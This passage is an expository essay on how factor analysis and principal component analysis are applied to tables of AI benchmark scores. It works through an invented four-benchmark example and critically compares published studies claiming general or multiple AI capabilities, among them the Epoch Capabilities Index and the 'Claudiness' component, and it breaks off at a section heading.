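# Factor Indeterminacy, Rotation and Model Equivalence: What Benchmark Correlations Can Show About AI Capabilities

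## Benchmark scores, principal components and common factors

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that describe the correlations among many measured variables using a smaller number of unmeasured variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century from the results of mental tests. Principal component analysis is a related method that compresses many variables into a few weighted sums. Researchers have recently applied both to artificial intelligence. They collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule), reduce the table of scores to a few factors or components, and often interpret these as the capabilities that produced the scores.

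Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford, points out that researchers commonly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. Any single benchmark can mislead, because its questions may have leaked into an AI model's training data or its answer key may contain mistakes. If ten flawed mathematics benchmarks largely agree, what they have in common should be a better guide to mathematical ability than any one of them. Factor analysis defines "what they have in common" exactly, but more narrowly than the phrase suggests.

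### Scores and correlations

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. Kearns built his from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. Its operators closed it in March 2025 because its tests no longer suited newer models. His matrix covers 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems that ranges from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Each cell holds the share of a subtask's questions that one model answered correctly.

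Analysts usually standardise the columns first, subtracting each column's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has mean 0 and variance 1, and a score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the average AI model. The correlation r between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardised scores across all the AI models. It is 1 when the two columns rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. The square of r is the share of the variance in one column that a straight-line prediction from the other would recover. Kearns uses rank correlation, which replaces scores with ranks, because he only wants to know whether the same AI models do better across tasks.

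Every pair of subtasks in Kearns's table correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The average correlation is 0.64. The highest is 0.93, between two tasks that both require recalling attributes from a structured list, and the lowest is 0.11, between a sports question set and a logic puzzle about liars. Kearns also reviews two earlier studies of AI benchmarks that found broadly positive correlations, with averages of 0.56 and 0.73.

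Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported a positive manifold, a set of correlations that are all positive, in people. He compared the standing of preparatory-school pupils in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two musical tones apart. The fifteen correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.83, although the main correlation in that series of experiments rested on only 22 children. Ranking the subjects by their correlation with any one of them gave nearly the same order, with classics highest and music and tone discrimination lowest. From this he concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", to which each activity adds something specific. He estimated that this common element accounted for 99% of the variance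 in classics, 74% in mathematics and 49% in music. It is the general factor, later written *g*. Spearman declined to speculate on what it was, and he asked for much more evidence before anyone accepted his conclusion.

Spearman wrote that university students are a selected group and more alike than schoolchildren, so their test results should correlate less. A correlation therefore depends on the population as well as the pair of tests. Likewise, the same benchmarks can correlate much less strongly across a few leading AI models than across a set that also includes hundreds of small and old ones.

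### An invented example

A table with 19 columns is too large to work through by hand, so the example below is smaller and uses invented numbers. It has four benchmarks, two of mathematics and two of reading. The correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.32 between benchmarks in different subjects.

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
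| Maths 2 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reading 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Reading 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1 |

Researchers hope to find roughly this pattern. Kearns sets out two conditions. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with benchmarks of something else (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with history trivia as with other mathematics benchmarks, the scores would give no reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability. The invented table meets both conditions and is also a positive manifold.

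### The common factor model

The modern form of Spearman's idea is the common factor model, a hypothesis about where the scores come from. In matrix notation it is a single line:

x = Λf + e

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, gives a full statement of its assumptions. With p benchmarks and m factors, where m is smaller than p, the symbols are these:

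- x is the list of one AI model's p standardised scores. These are the only quantities that anyone observes.
- f is the list of that AI model's m factor scores, its values on the common factors. Each factor has mean 0 and variance 1.
- Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with p rows and m columns. The loading λ in row j and column k is the amount by which the expected score on benchmark j rises when factor k rises by one unit. Loadings belong to the benchmarks and are the same for all AI models.
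- e is the list of p unique factors, one for each benchmark. Each holds whatever affects that benchmark and no other.
- Φ (phi) is the table of correlations among the common factors. If the factors do not correlate, Φ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- Ψ (psi) is the table of variances of the unique factors. In the standard version it has zeros off the diagonal, which means that the unique factors do not correlate with one another.

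The unique factors also have no correlation with the common ones. It follows that the common factors alone must account for every correlation between benchmarks, and a short calculation shows how. With standardised scores, the correlation matrix is the average of x multiplied by its own transpose x', the same list written as a row. Substituting Λf + e for x produces four terms. The two that pair f with e average to zero, by assumption. The term in f alone becomes ΛΦΛ', because the average of ff' is Φ, and the term in e alone becomes Ψ. So the correlations that the common factor model implies are

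ΛΦΛ' + Ψ

When the factors do not correlate, the formula gives the correlation between two benchmarks as the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second.

Suppose two uncorrelated factors underlie the correlations in the invented table. Each mathematics benchmark loads 0.8 on the first factor and 0.2 on the second, and each reading benchmark loads 0.2 and 0.8. The two mathematics benchmarks should then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark should correlate 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are the correlations in the table, so the common factor model with these loadings fits perfectly.

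Spearman's case is the same model with one factor, where each correlation is the product of two loadings. There are three ways to split any four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations in each split gives three products, and the model implies that they are equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. In Spearman's table, the three products for classics, French, English and music are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42, which is very close. For the invented benchmarks they are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.10, so that table requires at least two factors.

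The loadings also divide the variance of each benchmark. The part due to the common factors is the communality, which is the sum of the benchmark's squared loadings when the factors are uncorrelated. In the example, that is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for each of the four benchmarks. The remaining 0.32 is the unique variance, the diagonal entry of Ψ. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, split unique variance into a specific part, which is systematic but confined to one test, and random error of measurement. For an AI benchmark, the specific part might be the effect of an odd answer format that some AI models handle badly, which would recur if one ran the benchmark again.

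Four benchmarks are too few for two factors. If every loading can vary freely, the two-factor model has more unknowns than the table has entries, so the table does not determine the communalities. The example yields 0.68 only because it assigns all four benchmarks the same unique variance. Preacher and MacCallum relay a recommendation of at least four tests per factor, which would mean eight benchmarks here. The small table is useful for showing the arithmetic, but a study should not copy its design.

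With real data, the analyst has to estimate the loadings by searching for values of Λ, Φ and Ψ whose implied correlations are as close as possible to the observed ones. Exploratory factor analysis leaves all the loadings free. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher sets some of them to zero in advance, for instance by assuming that reading benchmarks do not depend on the mathematics factor, and then tests how much this worsens the fit.

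Two assumptions are less plausible for AI models than for schoolchildren. The first is that scores rise in a straight line with the factors. Benchmark scores cannot go below 0 or above 100%, and they tend to follow an S-shaped curve as AI models grow. Kearns found that the fit improved when he transformed the scores to allow for this. The second, which statistical inference relies on, is that the rows are draws from some population. Kearns doubts that AI models form a population in the usual sense, since companies may release only the systems that do well in internal tests and the field turns over quickly.

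### Principal components

Principal component analysis requires no hypothesis about where scores come from. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised benchmark scores that varies most across AI models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and they add up to the number of benchmarks.

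For the invented table, the eigenvalues are 2.32, 1.04, 0.32 and 0.32. The first component gives each benchmark a weight of 0.5, so it equals twice the AI model's average score. It accounts for 2.32/4, or 58%, of the variance. The second component has weights of 0.5 for the mathematics benchmarks and −0.5 for the reading ones, so it measures how much better an AI model does at mathematics than at reading. It accounts for another 26%. One can take the last two components as the differences between the two benchmarks within each pair, and each accounts for 8%.

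An analyst computes a principal component from benchmark scores but assumes that a common factor produces them. Edwards (2024) describes the common factor model as one in which measures are outcomes of unobserved variables, while principal component analysis is consistent with the measures forming the construct. An average score of this kind resembles a price index, because somebody chose the basket and the weights, and a different basket would give a different index. Navarro and Foxcroft conclude in their statistics textbook that an analyst who wants to identify underlying structure should prefer factor analysis.

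Common factors account only for the variance that benchmarks share, but a principal component is a weighted sum of whole scores, so it also includes some of each benchmark's unique variance. In the example, each of the four benchmarks has a unique variance of 0.32 and a squared weight of 0.25, so unique variance contributes 0.32 of the first component's variance of 2.32, or about 14%. For the second component, it contributes 0.32 out of 1.04, or 31%.

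The effect shows when one tries to rebuild the correlations from two components and compares the result with the two factors above.

| | Invented table | Two common factors | Two principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one benchmark accounted for | 1 in all | 0.68 (the other 0.32 is unique) | 0.84 |
| Correlation within a pair | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Correlation across pairs | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

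The components account for more variance than the common factors but reproduce the correlations less well. Components are constructed to maximize the variance they account for, so a high percentage of variance explained is poor evidence that an analysis has found the sources of the scores. Kearns argues algebraically that reading principal components as common factors means using the common factor model with the term e set to zero, which assumes that prompt wording, answer format and labelling mistakes never distort benchmark scores. Preacher and MacCallum note, however, that the two methods give similar results when all the communalities are high.

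Their article takes its title from Armstrong's 1967 cautionary tale about an analyst named Tom Swift, who measures 63 metal boxes in eleven ways. The measurements depend on only five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift's analysis yields three dimensions that cover 90.7% of the variance, and one of them combines density with cost per pound. Armstrong took this as a warning against using factor analysis to generate theories. Preacher and MacCallum reply that Swift computed principal components rather than doing factor analysis, kept too few of them, and forced them to be uncorrelated although the boxes' dimensions were correlated. The 90.7% figure was accurate, but it did not show that Swift had missed two of the five properties.

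### How many to keep

Swift kept three components because he followed the popular rule of keeping those with eigenvalues above 1. The rule assumes that a component should account for at least as much variance as a single benchmark does. Preacher and MacCallum find little justification for it in practice, and cite studies in which it gave too many factors and others in which it gave too few. One difficulty is that even unrelated variables show small chance correlations in a finite sample, and these correlations push the largest eigenvalues above 1.

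Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real table, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real table's components or factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank. The procedure indicated five factors for Kearns's 19 subtasks. Parallel analysis is one of the better rules for deciding how many components or factors to keep, though Preacher and MacCallum advise combining it with other checks and with knowledge of the subject.

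In the invented table, whether parallel analysis keeps the second component depends on the sample size. The component's eigenvalue is 1.04. With several thousand AI models, the second eigenvalue of random data would be closer to 1 than that, so the analyst would keep the component. With three dozen AI models, the random value would be nearer 1.1, and the analyst would drop the component, even though the contrast between mathematics and reading is built into the example. A version of parallel analysis designed for factors, which first replaces the ones on the diagonal with estimates of the communalities, would be less likely to lead to this mistake. The number of dimensions a published analysis reports therefore depends partly on how many AI models the researchers had and which version of the rule they used.

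### What the correlations leave open

Suppose the analyst has settled on two factors and the fit is perfect, as in the example. The loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce the table of correlations, but Preacher and MacCallum point out that for any set of loadings, infinitely many others fit equally well. Mixing the two factors in the right way, which is called rotation, gives new factors with new loadings but the same correlations. So the correlations do not determine which axes should be called "mathematics" and "reading", or whether those names are right at all.

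They do not determine the factor scores either. An AI model might have standardised scores of 1.2 and 0.8 in mathematics and 0.4 and −0.4 in reading. Its score on the first principal component is half the sum, 1.0, which anyone with the data can check. For its factor scores, the common factor model has four equations, the first of which is 1.2 = 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂ + e₁, but six unknowns: two common factors and four unique ones. Peeters states the general case, in which p observed scores cannot determine p + m unobserved values. One can estimate an AI model's position on a factor, but more than one position is compatible with its scores, even when the loadings are known exactly.

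The correlations alone do not show which explanation is true. Common factors can produce a positive manifold, but other mechanisms can produce the same correlations, including some in which nothing corresponds to a general ability. Spearman's bracketed phrase "or group of Functions" already allowed for that possibility.

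## What has been claimed from tables of benchmark scores

Since 2023, several research groups have applied these methods to real benchmark scores. They disagree about how many capabilities language models have and what to call them, and some claim much more than others.

### Early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed that *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* was the first such study. They used scores from HELM, a public suite of language tasks, for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, with 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They kept 27 of the suite's 34 tasks and dropped the others mostly because they had missing scores or no clear cognitive basis.

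Burnell and colleagues chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs a solution's fit against its complexity. They ran a factor analysis with an oblimin rotation, which lets the factors correlate, and the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. To help name them, the first author labelled each task with the main ability he thought it tested. Reading and summarising tasks loaded mostly on one factor, which they named comprehension. Tasks of predicting the next piece of text loaded mostly on a second, named language modelling, and mathematics and pattern puzzles on a third, named reasoning.

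The three-factor model fit the data badly. CFI and TLI, two common measures of how much a model improves on one in which no tests correlate, were 0.70 and 0.61, when by convention they should be at least 0.95. RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, was 0.26 and should be at most 0.08. Burnell and colleagues call these figures "somewhat poor" and say they expected as much from a small sample. That is plausible, since 27 tasks have 351 correlations and 29 models are very few for estimating them. But if the sample is too small to produce a good fit, it is also too small to show that three factors are the right description. They added a Bayesian factor analysis, which they consider more robust with few cases, and it also gave three factors with largely the same tasks on each. This tests whether the result depends on the method, but not whether it depends on the sample, because both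 analyses used the same 29 models.

The published factor scores give another reason to doubt the reasoning factor. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and 003, score 3.11 and 3.58 on it. The next highest score is 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models fall between −0.01 and −0.60. Measured by the sum of squared scores, those two models account for 78% of the factor's variance. The factor therefore mainly separates two closely related models from all the others, and any task on which those two did unusually well would load on it. A test of social bias and a test of truthfulness have the highest loadings, ahead of the mathematics tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that both tests require a model to reason instead of falling back on stored knowledge. The loadings fit that explanation, but they also fit the more mundane one that OpenAI's two best models were better at avoiding bias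 and falsehood.

Burnell and colleagues' best evidence that the factors are separate abilities comes from outside the score matrix. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, correlated 0.44 with the reasoning scores and −0.50 with the language modelling scores. The negative correlation makes sense, because instruction tuning moves a model away from pure text prediction. It is also fairly robust, staying near −0.4 in a recalculation from the published scores that leaves out the lowest-scoring model. The positive correlation roughly halves when the two InstructGPT models are left out.

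For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many entries were slight variants of one another, so they analysed only 591. They chose 12 tests and assigned them in advance to four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical studies of people.

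Their planned model, with the four abilities under one general factor, failed because the estimation returned negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single dimension, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (TLI 0.81), and a two-factor model was not much better (0.87). They then tried a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests, here the reading and knowledge tests, also load on a narrower one. They also let the unique factors of three pairs of tests correlate, which the standard common factor model does not allow. This version fitted acceptably on most measures (CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.089), and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

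Ilić and Gignac chose this model after looking at the data they used to judge its fit, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been for the model they had planned. Nine of the twelve tests are from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three composites of subject knowledge correlate at 0.98 or 0.99. Some of the general factor may therefore be skill at one kind of exam. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the figure.

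Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Intelligence tests need novel problems, and language models train on so much text that a high score may reflect only what a model has already learned. Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that achievement may be the better-supported interpretation.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to fit scaling laws to existing models. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and researchers normally have to train a series of models to fit one. Ruan and colleagues instead collected scores for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families and ran a principal component analysis. Their text lists eight benchmarks, but the published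 table of scores has no column for one of them, the mathematics test GSM8K.

The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues call "general capability". They call the second "reasoning capability", because it emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third "programming capability". They call the three together "principal capabilities" and state that these are functions of observed scores, "not latent variables to be estimated".

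They also tested whether the components were useful. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They then used the components of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on AgentBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to act over several steps, and report that the prediction was precise. This is good evidence that a few weighted sums preserve much of what matters in the scores, whatever the components are called.

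### A single index and a single factor

Later researchers have mostly moved towards one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The index puts all of them on one scale with this formula:

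score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the formula predicts a score of 50% when capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores fill about a fifth of the cells in the full score matrix.

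The formula gives each model one capability value, so fitting it could not have produced two. Ho and colleagues write that the method assumes a single number can capture capabilities, "which is of course not the case", and that they chose it for simplicity. They looked for places where it failed and found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues also mention that Burnham analysed much the same data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness".

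Epoch AI still maintains the index, which now combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The current version uses Bayesian estimation and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which its *Domain-specific ECI* presents as a way to see how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks are included. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude's overperformance in software engineering had lasted through most generations, while its underperformance in mathematics might be narrowing.

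Epoch AI justifies using a single index by pointing to the correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in its account of the method), the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This gap is small, so the categories barely meet the standard for discriminant validity.

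Replacing the correlations of 0.68 and 0.32 in the invented table with Epoch's medians, 0.79 and 0.68, gives eigenvalues of 3.15, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.21. With a gap this small, the first component accounts for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis of the components would discard the second, even though the difference between the categories is still in the table.

Epoch AI also warns that some of the correlations come from pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. The range of models matters too, as it did with Spearman's students and schoolchildren. Scores from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

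The latest factor analysis covered here is in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026). The paper uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues call this strong evidence for a "general capability" factor and conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

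Their experiments suggest that the result holds only for benchmarks like those ten. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models, and the average score on these tests correlated 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. That estimate is very imprecise because it comes from at most ten models, but a factor analysis that included many such puzzles might well have found more than one factor.

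### Why the counts and names differ

| Study | Models × benchmarks | Method | Dimensions reported | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Factor analysis | 3 (82% of variance) | Comprehension, language modelling, reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Bifactor model | 1 general (65.6%) and 1 narrower | Artificial general ability; knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 × 8 | Principal components | 3 (about 97%) | General, reasoning, programming |
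| Ho and colleagues | 179 × 38, mostly empty | One-capability formula | 1, by assumption | Capability |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | Factor analysis | 1 (75%) | General capability |

Kearns reports five factors from 19 puzzle and language tasks, which widens the range further. The percentages are not comparable across rows, because principal components also include each benchmark's unique variance.

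Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because four of their 27 tasks directly tested a model's grasp of ordinary text, and most of those used the same measure of prediction error. They had no programming tasks, so they could not have found a programming factor. Ruan and colleagues had one programming benchmark, HumanEval, and their third component mostly reflects it. A common factor model would treat variance found only in HumanEval as unique variance, not as a factor. The programming capability they reported may be real, but they cannot separate it from the peculiarities of HumanEval with only one benchmark.

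The studies also use the word "reasoning" differently. For Burnell and colleagues it includes the tests of bias and truthfulness, while for Ruan and colleagues it combines mathematics with coding. Ilić and Gignac expected a reasoning factor but found none separate from the general factor. They had assigned to fluid reasoning both GSM8K and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, GSM8K loads 0.96 on reasoning, but HellaSwag loads −0.04 on reasoning and 0.88 on comprehension.

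### Four strengths of claim

These researchers make four kinds of claim, each stronger than the one before:

1. The scores compress well. A few numbers per AI model reproduce most of the score matrix.
2. The scores have k dimensions, where k is a particular number such as one or three.
3. Dimension j is a named skill, such as reasoning.
4. One ability causes the scores. AI models that do well on many benchmarks do so because they have more of it.

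Compressing the invented table takes only arithmetic, and the count of two dimensions follows from the common factor model. Calling one dimension "mathematics" requires choosing a particular pair of axes. Saying that mathematical ability produced the mathematics scores requires a theory of how AI models come to answer questions correctly, which the table does not provide.

Ho and colleagues claim little more than that benchmark scores can be compressed, since they chose one dimension for convenience and reject it as a literal description. Ruan and colleagues also base their predictions on compression, but they make some stronger claims. They call their components interpretable directions, which is a claim about named skills, and they conclude that programming capability drives performance on agent tasks. That conclusion depends on the axis being programming rather than a mixture of skills.

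Burnell and colleagues make the second and third claims. They present three dimensions as a finding and name them, though they grant that interpreting factors is "inherently somewhat subjective". They also lean towards the claim that several underlying abilities cause the scores, suggesting that models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure" and that varied comprehension tasks appear to rely on the same ability.

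Ilić and Gignac come closer to claiming that one ability causes the scores, but they write only that their results suggest "the possibility of underlying general processes", and that models may share a common efficiency in processing information. Haznitrama and colleagues hedge less, citing both that paper and the one by Burnell and colleagues as indicating "the existence of a common underlying intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, however, had concluded from their three factors that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

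## Patterns that principal components produce by construction

Haznitrama and colleagues treated one large factor, with a high loading for every benchmark, as strong evidence of a general capability. Part of such a result follows from algebra when every pair of benchmarks correlates positively. The first principal component must then have a positive weight for every benchmark, and the average correlation sets a minimum for its share of the variance. Some features of the later components, and of the correlations that remain after the first is removed, would also appear whatever the benchmarks measured.

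### The signs of the weights

The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Its variance is the sum, over all pairs of benchmarks, of the two weights multiplied by the benchmarks' correlation, counting each benchmark as a pair with itself. If all the correlations are positive, any pair with weights of opposite sign lowers this sum. Removing the minus signs would raise the variance and leave the squared weights unchanged, so the best weights must all have the same sign, which analysts take to be positive. This is an instance of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices with positive entries.

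The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, so the products of their weights on each benchmark must sum to zero. If the first component's weights are all positive, the second and every later component must therefore have both positive and negative weights. In the invented table, the second component contrasts mathematics with reading. Any other positively correlated benchmarks would also have produced some contrast.

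The same pattern appears outside psychology. *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) describes a factor analysis of ten attributes of cars. The first factor correlates positively with price, engine size, weight, length and everything else except petrol mileage, so it amounts to the size of the car. The second, which Shalizi chose to be uncorrelated with the first, contrasts price and horsepower with the number of passengers, and ranges from minivans to sports cars. Both factors describe cars sensibly, but Shalizi regards them as a redescription of the data.

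Shalizi's notebook page *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) extends the same theorem to common factors by applying it to the part of the correlation matrix that the factors account for. If all the correlations are positive, one can always choose axes so that the largest factor correlates positively with every variable. Krijnen's *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices* (2004) proves that in a model with a single factor, positive covariances imply positive loadings. If a general factor means only a factor on which every test loads positively, it therefore adds no information beyond the positive manifold. The positive manifold itself is a finding about AI models, because the algebra does not guarantee it.

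### How large the first component must be

Give each of p benchmarks the same weight, 1/√p, so that the squares add up to 1. The variance of the resulting sum is the total of all the entries in the correlation matrix, divided by p. Those entries are p ones on the diagonal and p(p − 1) correlations with an average of r̄, so the variance is 1 + (p − 1)r̄. The first component has the largest variance of any weighted sum and therefore at least this much. Since the total variance is p, it follows that

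first component's share ≥ (1 + (p − 1)r̄)/p

In the invented table, r̄ is 0.44, so the formula gives a minimum of 58%. This equals the share found earlier because equal weights happen to be the best ones for that table. The minimum falls towards r̄ as benchmarks are added. With a mean correlation of 0.71, it is 77% for five benchmarks and 72% for twenty.

How far the actual share exceeds the minimum depends on how uneven the correlations are. Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021), in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*, derived lower bounds on the largest eigenvalue, and on how nearly equal its weights are, for matrices whose correlations have a given mean and variance. They conclude that a distinctly large eigenvalue with nearly equal weights is a generic feature of certain correlation matrices, whatever their size. When benchmarks all correlate about equally,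 the first component is close to a plain average, and its share adds little information beyond r̄.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the mean correlation when the first eigenvalue is known. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed frontier AI models and reports a first component with an eigenvalue of 9.53 and 79.4% of the variance. These figures imply twelve benchmarks with a mean correlation of at most 0.78. The paper counts the result as support for its hypothesis that one factor dominates, and adds that parallel analysis keeps only one factor, since 9.53 far exceeds the 1.79 found in random data. But the columns of random data are unrelated, so exceeding 1.79 by this margin mainly confirms that the benchmarks correlate.

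Positive correlations alone do not make one factor's share of the variance large. Shalizi generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for five variables, with positive entries and no causes behind them, and fitted one common factor to each. The factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, and for 29% when he limited the correlations to between 0 and 0.5. These results are roughly what one would expect, because if all the loadings are equal, each correlation and each communality equals the squared loading, so the factor's share equals the mean correlation.

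The one-factor shares of about 75% in recent benchmark studies are well above Shalizi's 47% and the roughly one-third he gives as typical for intelligence tests. Benchmark scores do correlate unusually strongly across AI models, but the average correlation shows this without any factor analysis.

Some published shares of variance are higher because they use a smaller denominator. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested language models on eight tasks in Danish, from citizenship test questions to news summaries. Their first principal component held 75% of the total variance, which means the mean correlation between tasks was at most 0.71. However, they write in the abstract that one factor explains 95% of the variance. In their factor analysis, the first two factors account for 93% and 7%, which add up to 100%. These percentages appear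 to be shares of the variance that the factors explain, which leaves out each task's unique variance.

### Claudiness

For the component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham started with the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had been run with several reasoning settings, he combined them by taking the highest score.

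Principal component analysis requires a complete table, so he had to fill in the missing scores. He first applied a logit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. He then estimated each missing score from the five nearest neighbours, the models whose other scores were most similar, giving more weight to closer models.

The first component accounted for about half the variance, and Burnham reports that its weights were all positive and did not vary much. The twelve largest run from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems). The formula implies that the mean correlation in his completed table was at most about 0.5, compared with Epoch AI's median of 0.73. The two figures cover different benchmarks and models, and Burnham's table includes estimated entries, so the gap shows how much a "general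 capability" share can depend on how the data are prepared.

The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
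| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Burnham first described the component as strength in agentic (multi-step) tasks and weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague replied that the component was Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

Since the first component's weights were all positive, the second had to give some benchmarks positive weights and others negative weights, so it was always going to be read as "good at this but bad at that". A high score on it means that a model's vision scores are low relative to its agentic scores, compared with other models, not that the model is poor at vision in absolute terms. The sign is also arbitrary. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI, so Burnham could have reversed the signs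 and named the component after that company instead.

The algebra did not require the five highest-scoring models to come from one developer, or the benchmarks to divide so neatly into agentic tasks and the rest, so these are the informative parts of the result. The imputation weakens them a little. Only one of the seven benchmarks above, FrontierMath Tier 4, is also among the twelve with the largest weights on the first component. If few models had taken the other six, many of the scores on those six would be estimates based on similar models, often from the same developer. Burnham does not report how many cells he filled. If a parallel analysis gave a borderline result, the comparison would be fair only if the random tables had the same gaps, filled in the same way.

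Epoch AI's later comparison of Claude models by subject is better evidence because it does not depend on a second component, but its method still forces part of the pattern. It compares each model's subject score with a general index fitted to all the model's benchmarks, so a model that is above its index in software engineering will tend to be below it in some other subject. The method does not determine which subject that will be, so the shortfall in mathematics is a finding. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence that developers train many abilities separately (a "contingent" world) rather than simply raising a single underlying one (a "deep" world).

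### One component over time

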